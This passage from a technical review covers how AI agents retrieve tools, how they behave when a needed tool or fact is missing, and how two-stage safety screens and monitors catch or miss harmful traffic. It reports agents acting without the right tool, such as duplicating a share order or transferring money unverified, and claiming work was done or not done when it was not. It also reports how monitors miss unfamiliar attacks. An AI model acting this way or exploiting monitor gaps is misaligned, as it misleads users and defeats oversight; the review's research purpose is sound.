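Some retrievers also consider what the agent has already done. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) studied the retrieval of *skills*, which are reusable procedures for an agent. Skills chosen from the first instruction did not cover needs that appeared later. Searching only on the latest step could return a skill that fit that step but conflicted with something earlier in the task. Adding the full history to the search did not improve it. A short record of the goal, the tools already used and the failures so far worked better than either.

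A system can also learn which tools work. *RATED* (2026) rates a tool's usefulness by both how well it matches the search and how reliably it runs, since a well-matched tool may be out of service. But the system learns only from the tool that the agent chose, so it gets no evidence about tools that never reach the shortlist.

Using history also means one mistake can affect later searches, because each search is based on the record of earlier calls. *TRACER* (2026) tests its retriever in two ways. In one, the test replaces a wrong call with the right one before the next step. In the other, the agent continues from its own mistake. The paper uses the first method as its main test because it isolates the retriever, but the resulting scores do not include the damage from accumulated errors.

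### When the agent does not know what it lacks

Another search helps only if the agent realises that it needs one. MCP-Zero stops searching when the model decides that it has suitable tools or that none exist. After a failed search, the model has little evidence for this decision, because a missing tool and a badly worded search can produce the same unhelpful results.

In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) traced most of their system's misses to the agent. Their company, Arcade, runs a service that connects agents to tools. They examined 327 sessions in which OpenAI's Codex agent carried out office tasks across several apps. The first search missed the tools for 24 required calls, and the team attributed only one of these misses to the ranking. In ten other cases, the tool appeared later, when the agent searched for a part of the task it had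 left out of its first search. The tools for the remaining 13 calls never appeared in any search.

The language model that explored Zhang's catalogue by category had a similar weakness. It left 241 shortlists incomplete, and in 162 of them the main cause was that it omitted a function that would have supplied an input to another function on the list.

An agent can also stop because it has found something that looks close enough. Mazhar and colleagues describe a task that required finding which video game a customer had bought on a certain date. The agent using MCP-Zero opened a collection called Purchase History, found a record marked "Accessories" with no game title, and concluded that it could not determine the answer. BRIA searched two databases in separate branches and found the title in a collection called Customers.

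Agents can also wrongly conclude that a tool is missing. When GPT-6 Luna had every tool it needed, it still failed 18 of 75 retail tasks. In 15 of those failures it stopped early, usually after concluding that no available tool could complete the chain. So when an agent says a tool is missing, that is weak evidence that the retriever missed it.

Software could check for some gaps in a shortlist. If a tool needs a refund transaction number and nothing on the shortlist produces one, the shortlist is probably incomplete. Such dependencies are common. In a set of 1,181 tools that Arcade maintains, 504 need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply. But the check requires tools to declare their outputs as well as their inputs, and none of the 257 tools in Zhang's second test did so.

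Each extra search also costs money, because the agent has to send the conversation to the model again. In Arcade's tests, sessions with one search used a median of 28% less input than sessions with a fixed list of 100 tools, while sessions with three searches used 32% more.

### What deployed systems report

Several companies have published figures for the tool search systems they run. Each company in the table tested its own system. The results for Microsoft, PayPal and the cloud gateway come secondhand from Partee and colleagues.

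| System | Tools searched | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 44,453 (ToolRet) | Every needed tool in the top ten for 45.2% of requests |
| Arcade | 100 | Every needed tool returned by the first search in 93% of 327 sessions |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry | ToolRet | Recall@10 of 42.3% |
| PayPal's SCOUT | Company catalogue of over 2,000 | Success in the top five for 95.6% of 45 requests |
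| A cloud provider's tool gateway | Company catalogue of over 3,000 | Recall of 98% in the top 15 |

The highest figures come from the companies' own test requests and the lowest from the public benchmark. PayPal's higher figure does not mean its retriever is better than Microsoft's, because the catalogues, requests and measures all differ. PayPal's result is also based on 43 successes out of 45, which is consistent with a true rate of about 85% to 99%.

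Arcade's system is the same in both rows, but its results depend heavily on the test. The office tasks involved only 100 tools, while the company's public catalogue has about 8,200, so the 93% is weak evidence of how often the system would find every tool in the full catalogue. On ToolRet, the system did much better than BM25, which completed 28.8% of requests, but it still left more than half incomplete. Partee and colleagues found no published evaluation of the similar search features from OpenAI and Amazon.

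These figures also leave out an earlier filter. Organisations using Arcade choose which tools each agent may use, and the system searches only those. The median customer setup starts with 30 tools, less than 0.4% of the catalogue. Even a retriever with perfect recall on those 30 cannot find a tool that an administrator did not think to include.

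## What the model does when the right option is missing

Suppose the company's assistant receives a shortlist without the refund tool. It could *abstain*, which means declining to answer or asking for help. It could also search again, answer from memory, invent a refund date, or use a substitute, such as a tool that reports when the warehouse received the return.

In the success formula, *b* counts only correct answers, so abstaining counts as a failure, just as a wrong answer does. Users are likely to care about the difference. Suppose the right item is missing for 150 of 1,000 requests, and the model still answers 30 of those correctly. The success rate is the same whether it abstains on 100 of the other 120 or on none of them, but 20 users get a wrong answer in the first case and 120 in the second.

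### Retrieved text discourages abstaining

A model can answer wrongly because the retrieved text lacks the necessary information or because the model misreads text that contains it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these two causes. It defines retrieved text as *sufficient* if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

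Applying this label doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can use it on live requests. Given the definition and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

The team then tested several models on three sets of questions. In one set, where each question requires combining two to four facts, the retrieved text was insufficient to answer 55.4% of the questions. The table shows how often three models abstained.

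| Model | Without retrieved text | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

The models abstained less often with retrieval, even when the retrieved text did not contain the answer. When the text was insufficient, they tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that needed several facts. Claude abstained more than the other two models but also answered fewer questions correctly. Even with sufficient text, most of the models' failures were wrong answers, so better retrieval alone would not have removed them.

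The leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training or guessed correctly between two options. In other cases, the text supplied one fact that they could combine with what they had learned in training.

Joren and colleagues suggest that giving a model any text at all makes it more confident. A retriever probably strengthens this effect, because the model has to reject every plausible candidate before it abstains.

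Newer models still have this problem. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, tested 33 models on artificial business documents, such as leases. A program generated the documents from a database, so Roig knew exactly which facts they contained. Some models that were good at finding facts still made up absent ones, and several invented answers more than 70% of the time in some tests. A model's score on questions that have answers is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave when the answer is missing.

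### Copying from the wrong record

A model can also treat a similar record as the right one. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, had a model write reports on 100 chest X-rays. The model worked from the X-ray alone, the X-ray plus three reports on similar X-rays, or the X-ray plus three reports chosen to describe different diseases. The table shows how often it reported a finding that appeared in the supplied reports but not in the radiologist's report on the patient. The accuracy score combines the share of reported findings that were right with the share of real findings the model reported.

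| Reports supplied | X-rays with a finding from another patient's report | Accuracy score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.20 |
| Similar X-rays | 76% | 0.40 |
| Deliberately mismatched | 98% | 0.04 |

Some of these findings could have matched the supplied reports by chance. To estimate how many, the team compared the reports the model wrote from the X-ray alone with the reports the retriever would have supplied, and found such a match for only 18% of X-rays. The model also copied text directly. With similar X-rays, 95% of its reports contained at least eight consecutive words that appeared in a supplied report but not in the radiologist's. In one case, it copied the statement that the patient's right breast was absent.

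Retrieval doubled the average accuracy score but also introduced false findings, which the average hid. The retriever often found no suitable report to copy from. For 24 of the 28 X-rays without disease, at least one of the three supplied reports described a disease. False findings were about as common among the closest matches as among the most distant, so the similarity score did not help identify them.

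The model, LLaVA-1.5, is old and general-purpose, and it missed most real findings under all three conditions. Current models probably copy less, but the retriever makes the same errors whichever model writes the report.

### Agents without the right tool

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely cited set of tests for tool use, includes 200 conversations in which the software removes a function that the user's request needs, then restores it on the next turn. While the function is missing, the model should say so or ask what to do. In another 200 conversations, all the tools stay available but the user leaves out a necessary detail, such as which stock to buy.

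The official score doesn't count what the model does on the turn when the function is missing. The benchmark's developers checked this turn in 2024 but dropped the check after eight days. They chose to score only whether the model could finish the task once the function was back.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, scored the turn with the missing function themselves. They counted how often each model tried to make a change anyway in 116 conversations where the missing function would have changed something, for example by moving a file or placing an order.

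| Model | Tried to make a change | Called the missing function | Reached the intended result another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29 of 116 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47 | 0 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 50 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 61 | 1 | 7 |

Most of the models acted in 40% to 53% of cases, nearly always with other tools. Some substitutes worked, such as copying a file and deleting the original when the function for moving files was missing. In other cases, the model did only a part of the request that didn't need the missing function. Acting without the right tool was not always a mistake, but it usually fell short of what the user had asked for.

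When the models held back, they asked for the missing detail or said the function was unavailable in 86.5% of their replies across both kinds of conversation. About 5% of the replies read as if the work were done or the missing detail were known.

In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 refused at some point in 65.5% of conversations where a function it needed was missing, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 66.5%. The rate was 10% for xLAM-2-8b, a small model trained specially to call tools. Two AI raters examined 78 conversations in which xLAM-2-8b had not refused and found that it had called the missing function in 92.3% of them.

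In one conversation, a user wanted to buy Tesla shares while the order function was missing from the model's tool list. The model called the function anyway, with the correct details. When the function was available again on the next turn, the model placed the order again, so the user had two orders. Software that rejected calls to unlisted tools would have prevented the duplicate.

Despite such errors, xLAM-2-8b's official score on these conversations was 73.5%, compared with 52.0% for GPT-5.4. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for tool use rewards making a call and so teaches models not to refuse. In a less obvious failure they describe, a user asked Qwen3-8B to fill a car's tank and start the engine, but the function for filling the tank was missing. The model started the engine without mentioning the fuel.

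### When the agent should stop for other reasons

An agent can have every tool it needs and still have good reason to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. The two versions in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and abstain from the other. It passes the pair only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

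The team tested 17 models. The table shows the average share of pairs passed in each of the eight categories. Only the first category removes a tool that the task needs.

| Category | Why the agent should stop | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | A needed tool is missing | 67% |
| Tool failure | The tool is there but fails | 56% |
| Emergent risk | A danger appears during the task | 55% |
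| Missing parameter | The request lacks a detail | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | The request has more than one meaning | 39% |
| High stakes | A mistake could do serious harm | 36% |
| Conflicting constraints | The request contradicts itself | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | The agent's sources disagree | 28% |

Overall scores ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven of the eight categories leave the right tool in place, so the overall scores are of little use for judging retrieval. For the missing-tool category, abstention was measured only on tasks each model could complete when the tool was present. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always abstained when it was missing, while GPT-5.5 abstained 78% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 57%.

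Abstaining would probably be harder when a retriever chooses the shortlist, because a similar tool would take the missing one's place. The right response would also change, because the missing tool would still be in the catalogue and the agent could search for it again.

Across all the versions in which agents should have abstained, they did so correctly in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7%, they carried on without objecting. In another 17.8%, they left the critical step undone but never said they were stopping, so the user might have assumed the work was complete. In the remaining 2.6%, they took the critical step and then claimed they hadn't.

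Agents sometimes acted even after recognising that something was missing. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a tool for verifying a payment was missing, then transferred $500 anyway. In the categories where the problem appeared during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned information that should have made the agent stop.

### Why confidence scores can miss the gap

A model's confidence is an unreliable way to detect a missing option when the model has to choose from a list, because the probabilities of the listed options add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives the refund tool a probability of 90%, the returns tool 8% and the shipment tool 2%. If the refund tool is missing and the other two keep their relative chances, the returns tool rises to 80%, and the model looks confident in the wrong tool.

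A model's confidence in its written answer can mislead in a different way. A common measure of this confidence is *perplexity*, which is calculated from the probability the model gives each token of its answer. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If every probability is 0.9, it is about 1.1. Low perplexity therefore means the model gave the answer's tokens high probabilities, whether the answer came from the retrieved text or from memory.

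In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) tested whether perplexity can identify answers that the retrieved text does not support. They used four small models and two sets of questions. In the first test, they compared supported answers with answers of similar length that contained a deliberately unsupported detail. When one answer of each kind was picked at random, the unsupported one had the higher perplexity 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and question set, compared with 50% expected by chance.

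They then gave the models only the top-ranked passage and let them answer normally. In two combinations of model and questions, the measure reversed.

| Model and questions | One passage | Two passages | Four passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 28.5% | 75.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 20.0% | 75.7% | 82.7% |

When the models were given one passage, their unsupported answers usually looked more certain than their supported ones. A system that treated low perplexity as a sign of reliability would therefore have approved the unsupported answers first. When the passage lacked the key fact, the models could fill it in from memory with high confidence. In some replies, the models declined to answer but repeated an unsupported name from the question, which made those replies easy to predict.

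The size of the reversal is uncertain, partly because only seven of the 100 answers in the Qwen test were supported. The results for one passage also came from a separate sample. Answers from memory count as unsupported here even when they are correct. But both reversals were statistically clear, and they occurred where retrieval had failed most often, which is where a warning would be most useful.

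Perplexity was also less useful on more varied material. On 875 human-labelled answers, it ranked the unsupported answer as less certain only 58% of the time.

### Noticing what has been left out

A system could have the model look for gaps directly instead of relying on confidence. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested an easy version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked them to list the missing lines.

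The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. Three of the models did much better at the reverse task, finding nearly all the Harry Potter lines that the researchers had added to the poems.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the models' attention mechanism is responsible, because it compares pieces of text with each other and a deleted line leaves no text to compare. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker in place of each missing line, which supports this explanation.

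These models date from mid-2025, and current ones may do much better. But a model behind a retriever has a harder task, because it never receives the original for comparison and has to work out from the request what should be there. The marker result suggests telling the model that it has received 10 of 2,000 tools and can request more. This would show that the list is incomplete, though it would not identify the missing tool.

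### Remedies and needless refusals

Any method that makes a model abstain more often can also make it refuse when the right option is present. If the first stage keeps the right option for most requests, even a small increase in needless refusals can outweigh the benefit.

One remedy is to let the model answer "none of these". The closest test is a part of BFCL that lists only functions unsuited to the request, so the model should make no call. A companion test includes a suitable function and checks whether the model makes a call. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests with its own standard software and compared the results with the published scores.

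| Model | Software | No call when nothing fits | Call when something fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original | 93.7% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | UniACE | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | 79.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UniACE | 79.8% | 37.5% |

With the new software, Gemini declined less often in both tests. Qwen was just as good at declining when nothing fitted, but it also failed to make most of the calls it should have made. The first column alone does not show these missed calls. The companion test may be very small, since all its scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, but how often a model declines clearly depends partly on the software around it.

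A single sentence in the prompt can also change how often a model holds back. After Liu and Han told Gemma 4 31B to ask before guessing, it held back 70.9% of the time when a function or detail was missing, up from 59.2%. It also acted less often when nothing was missing, 95.1% of the time, down from 97.8%.

Whether the instruction is worthwhile depends on how often the right tool is missing. If it is missing for 150 of 1,000 requests, then at these rates the instruction would prevent about 18 unwarranted actions and add about 23 needless delays. It would be worthwhile only if an unwarranted action did at least 1.3 times as much harm as a delay, which is likely for bank transfers but less likely for reminders.

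A more selective approach is to check whether the model has what it needs before it answers or acts. Joren and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. The system withheld answers whose predicted risk was too high. The operator chooses the cutoff, and a stricter one leaves more questions unanswered. Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict, because it would discard the 35% to 62% of answers that were correct anyway.

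When the system answered about 70% of the questions in one set, combining the sufficiency label with Gemini 1.5 Pro's confidence made its answers over 5% more accurate than using confidence alone did. The label did not improve accuracy for Gemma 2 27B on a harder set.

A sufficiency check can also approve text that leads to a wrong answer, because the definition of sufficiency requires only a plausible answer. If the retriever misses the current travel policy and returns last year's, the check will approve the outdated policy.

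The accuracy of the check matters a great deal for agents. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that looked for calls to unavailable functions or calls with made-up details. When it found one, it withdrew the call and told the model to reply without using a tool. In the missing-function conversations, GPT-5.4's refusal rate rose from 65.5% to 89.0%. But across six models and both kinds of conversation, task success fell in 11 of 12 cases. Much of the damage came from stopping the agent when it should have used a tool, which happened in 262 of the 302 conversations that failed only after the intervention.

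The team then used the benchmark's answers to intervene only at the correct turn, and replaced the bad call with a fixed refusal. Success rose in 11 of the 12 cases, by up to 13 percentage points. A real system has no such answers, so the result shows how much a perfect check could help.

Training models to abstain has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 3, on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. The model could learn to abstain more often, but it then gave fewer correct answers, and it still gave wrong answers more often than it abstained.

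Liu and colleagues report that, among the commercial models they tested, later Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. Claude Opus 4.7 abstained correctly in 79.0% of cases and completed 76.5% of the tasks it should have completed. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% but abstained correctly in only 43.6%.

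Popular benchmarks may encourage developers to favour action. When Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 percentage points. The model became more willing to act whether or not it had what it needed, but it got barely any better at telling whether it did.

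## Safety monitors behind a cheap first screen

A fast screen usually reads all the traffic and passes the conversations it flags to a slower, more accurate monitor, which decides whether to block the reply. Engineers call this handoff *escalation*. The monitor never receives the conversations that the screen doesn't flag, so it has no sign that the screen missed something. An agent with an incomplete shortlist, by contrast, can sometimes detect that none of its tools fits the request.

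### Why companies use screens

A strong monitor is usually a large language model, so running it on everything is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of a service.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the company's Safety Reasoner, a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select the content it reviews. Safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some OpenAI launches.

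Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful conversations it reads, but the company can afford to run it on only 100,000 conversations.

| Arrangement | Conversations the monitor reads | Harmful ones caught |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads everything | 1,000,000 | 90 |
| The monitor reads a random tenth | 100,000 | 9 |
| A screen picks the tenth, including 95 of the 100 harmful ones | 100,000 | about 86 |

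With the screen, the system misses four or five more harmful conversations than it would if the monitor read everything, but the monitor does a tenth of the work. The company could instead run a weaker monitor on all the traffic, but that monitor would have to catch more than 86% of harmful conversations to do better. A good screen can therefore make a service safer than it would otherwise be with the same resources. This benefit depends on the 95% figure, which is hard to establish.

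### Both stages have to flag it

The system catches a harmful conversation only if the screen flags it and the monitor flags it too. Let s₁ be the share of harmful conversations that the screen flags, and let s₂|₁ be the share of those flagged conversations that the monitor also flags. Then

detection = s₁ × s₂|₁

This is the success formula with *b* = 0. The second term covers only conversations that passed the screen, but developers often test a monitor on unfiltered harmful conversations. If s₂ is the monitor's recall in such a test, then s₁ × s₂ is correct only if the two stages' misses are unrelated.

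Suppose the screen flags 90 of 100 harmful conversations, and the monitor flags 80 when it reads all 100. The number that both flag depends on how far their misses overlap:

| Relationship between the misses | Caught by both stages |
|---|---|
| The monitor also misses all ten that the screen misses | 80 |
| The misses are unrelated | 72 |
| No conversation escapes both | 70 |

In general, detection is at least s₁ + s₂ − 1 and at most the smaller of s₁ and s₂. Either stage can lose cases, so the system loses fewer in total when both stages lose the same ones.

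### The two stages in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI published separate figures for the two stages in its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and other tools. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safeguards. The screen checks whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model checks whether it fits any category in a list of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. The system runs on all the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final reply.

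| Stage | What it has to distinguish | Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Biology from other topics | Examples resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Monitor | Dangerous biology from other biology | Deliberately hard examples, labelled by biologists | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recall figures gives 80.4%, but this is only an illustration because the figures come from different tests of different abilities. If both applied to the same set of harmful conversations, the detection rate would be between 79.8% and 83.8%, so it would make little difference whether the misses were independent.

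The screen's 96% recall is for biology in general, most of which is presumably harmless. Its recall for dangerous requests could be higher or lower, depending on how obviously biological they are compared with a typical biology request. The monitor's 84% probably understates its performance on typical harmful requests, because the test included borderline cases and cases that an earlier version had missed. The system also checks several parts of each exchange, so it may catch a harmful reply after missing the request.

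An attempt that gets past the monitors succeeds only if the agent also gives a harmful answer, which OpenAI trained it not to do. A detection rate of 80% therefore does not mean that one in five attempts succeeds. On a set of difficult prompts written by specialists, the agent's answers were safe 87.9% of the time without help from the monitors.

### Testing the whole system

A developer can avoid the multiplication by running both stages on the same harmful examples and counting how many the system catches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such results for biology and cybersecurity. The examples included borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic ones. Experts in the two fields helped check the examples.

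The first stage had also changed. The two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have more than one kind of screen. One is an updated version of the earlier topic classifier. Another reads the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If any screen flags the content, the system escalates it. The table shows the recall of the whole system.

| Area | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
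|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or replies alone, so they presumably count a conversation as caught if the system flags either part. If misses on prompts and replies were unrelated, checking both would catch 98.7% of the biology cases and 94.9% of the cybersecurity cases. But in cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as replies adds less than one percentage point to the share caught, so when the system misses a harmful reply, it has almost always missed the prompt too. This may be because attacks look much like defensive security work. Kramár and colleagues also found the two difficult to separate.

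These results are more useful than a product of separate scores, but they don't show which stage lost the remaining 5% of biology cases and 19% of cybersecurity cases. If the screens lost most of them, improving the reasoning model would recover few of them.

OpenAI kept the two-stage design for GPT-6 Astra and again let any screen escalate a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, Astra with suitable tools can find unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack heavily defended systems, with little human guidance. A single missed conversation could therefore do much more harm than with an earlier model, so a recall that was acceptable then may now be too low.

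Astra also has a separate monitor for harmful actions that the user didn't ask for. It reads the conversation and the agent's written reasoning and actions, and it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes because it runs while the agent works. With some of the ways developers can connect to the model, the monitor can't link separate requests into one record or stop the conversation automatically.

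### A screen that is almost free

OpenAI's first screen looks for a topic, while Anthropic's looks for signs of harm and so can send fewer harmless conversations to the monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first, one classifier reads everything. The second adds a smaller classifier as a screen. The third replaces that screen with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations.

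If the screen costs c₁ per conversation, the monitor costs c₂, and the screen passes on a share *f* of the traffic, then

average cost per conversation = c₁ + f × c₂

The smaller classifier cost about a third as much as the main one and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. Running the pair therefore cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the main classifier on everything. The smaller classifier accounted for 77% of that cost, so escalating less traffic would have saved little, and the team needed a less expensive screen.

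A probe adds almost no computation, because it reads activations the model has to compute anyway. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the team estimated that a probe reading every layer would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In a month-long test on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. With *c*₁ close to zero, the formula gives 0.055, down from 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction in computation that Cunningham and colleagues report.

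The researchers paid people to try to get around each version of the protection. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier reads everything | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
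| Small classifier as screen | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe as screen | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The rates of successful attack are similar, so there is no sign that adding a screen weakened the system. The evidence is limited because the counts are very small and the versions differed in other ways, including the models they used. Some of the savings came from these other changes, since a newer main classifier alone cut running costs threefold between the first version and the second. Experts outside the paid programme also found attacks on the second version that worked across the test questions, although this took considerable effort.

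Using two stages also lowers the refusal rate. If the service refused every request the probe flagged, it would refuse about one in 18. Because a flag leads only to a second check, the service refused one in 2,000. The team could therefore let the probe raise many false alarms to miss fewer harmful requests.

### Escalating only the uncertain cases

Google DeepMind's researchers tested a different arrangement, in which the screen can classify some prompts by itself. A probe on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each prompt for cyberattacks. The system treats prompts that score below a lower threshold as harmless and those that score above an upper threshold as harmful. A language model reads only the prompts in between.

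Suppose the probe scores 60% of harmful prompts above the upper threshold, 35% in the middle and 5% below the lower threshold. The probe catches the top 60% itself. If the language model catches 80% of those in the middle, the whole system catches 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 88% of harmful prompts. The bottom 5% never reach the language model, as with an ordinary screen.

Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a combined system can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, most of the error bars in the comparison overlap. The error measure also weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean the system catches more attacks. Google has since put probes informed by this work into the public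 versions of Gemini.

### Threshold and ranking

Lowering a screen's threshold for escalating conversations catches more of the harmful ones but gives the monitor more to read. The amount of extra reading depends on how well the screen *ranks* conversations, meaning how reliably it scores harmful ones above harmless ones. A screen that ranked perfectly could pass on every harmful conversation and nothing else, while one that scored at random would have to pass on about 95% of all traffic to catch 95% of the harmful conversations.

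In *WebOverlay*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on a task unrelated to safety, which was to find web pages where a cookie notice or similar pop-up covers the content. Their main model found 86.9% of these pages when it read everything. To save money, they put an older image detector in front of it and tried several thresholds on 2,364 pages.

| Threshold | Pages passed on | Pages with pop-ups lost at the screen |
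|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.9% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 88.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.25 | 74.7% | 13.6% |
| 0.30 | 62.6% | 21.0% |
| 0.40 | 46.7% | 31.0% |
| 0.50 | 36.4% | 39.8% |

When the detector cut the traffic roughly in half, it also removed 31% of the pages with pop-ups, so the whole system could find at most 69% of them, however good the main model was. No threshold solved the problem, because the detector ranked pages poorly. Given one page with a pop-up and one without, it scored the page with the pop-up higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores and 95% for the main model.

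Huang and colleagues conclude that a screen is worthwhile only if it costs almost nothing and ranks well. They recommend running the main model on every page and using the screen only when demand exceeds capacity. They can afford this because their main model costs $63 per million pages, far less than a reasoning model would. Pop-ups appeared on 18% of the pages, so even a perfect screen would have had to send that share to the main model. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer, so a screen that ranks them well could save more.

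### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar attacks

A screen that ranks well on familiar data may rank poorly on unfamiliar data. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage system to detect attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The system checks each prompt for known patterns, then runs a classifier that needs little compute, and passes the prompt to a small neural network only if the classifier is unsure.

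When the training and test attacks came from the same mix of sources, the lightweight classifier had an F1 score of 0.968, close to the best neural model's 0.974. The team then trained it on attacks from four sources and tested it on attacks from five others. The first two stages labelled 2,307 of the 3,196 new attacks (72%) as harmless, mostly with enough confidence that the system would skip the neural network. The network caught 397 of these, so the full system caught about 40% of the new attacks. When the network ran on every prompt, it caught 97.5%.

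The comparison makes the neural network look better than it is, because only 100 of the test prompts were harmless. The network's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 40 of them. Even so, the full system missed many attacks that its last stage could have caught.

When the team tripled the width of the score range in which prompts are escalated, the system's F1 on the new attacks rose from 0.478 to 0.573. On familiar attacks, F1 changed by at most 0.002, so a developer who tested only on those would see no reason to widen the range.

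Kramár and colleagues found a similar gap in a standard type of probe, which missed 10% of attacks in prompts like those it had trained on but 88% in a kind of prompt absent from its training data. A redesigned probe, trained on the same data, missed only 3% of attacks in the unfamiliar kind of prompt. Its miss rate still varied from 2% to 42% across five sets of attacks, compared with 6% to 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An average miss rate can therefore hide a category in which a screen misses many cases that the monitor would have caught.

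### Combining different screens

As with keyword and embedding searches, a second screen can recover some of what the first misses only if the two miss different conversations. Overlapping misses are therefore harmful when the screens work side by side, but they help when a case must pass through both in turn.

Screens that use different information are less likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from people testing the safeguards. The probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all three had been trained on similar data. Averaging the probe's score with the small text classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores. The gain may be slightly overstated because the team chose the weights on the same data it used for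 testing, but equal weights worked almost as well.

In Anthropic's third version, the averaging happens only after the probe escalates an exchange, so it can't recover exchanges that the probe scored too low. OpenAI's rule that any screen can escalate addresses these misses, but it sends more traffic to the monitor. If two screens each flag 5% of conversations, the monitor has to read between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the flagged conversations overlap.

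Majhi and colleagues found that only 23% of the errors made by one of their lightweight classifiers and the neural network overlapped, and they took this as a reason to run one after the other. But the network can correct the classifier's errors only on the prompts it receives. To benefit fully from the small overlap, the system would need another lightweight screen that recognises the attacks the first one confidently lets through.

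### Random escalation

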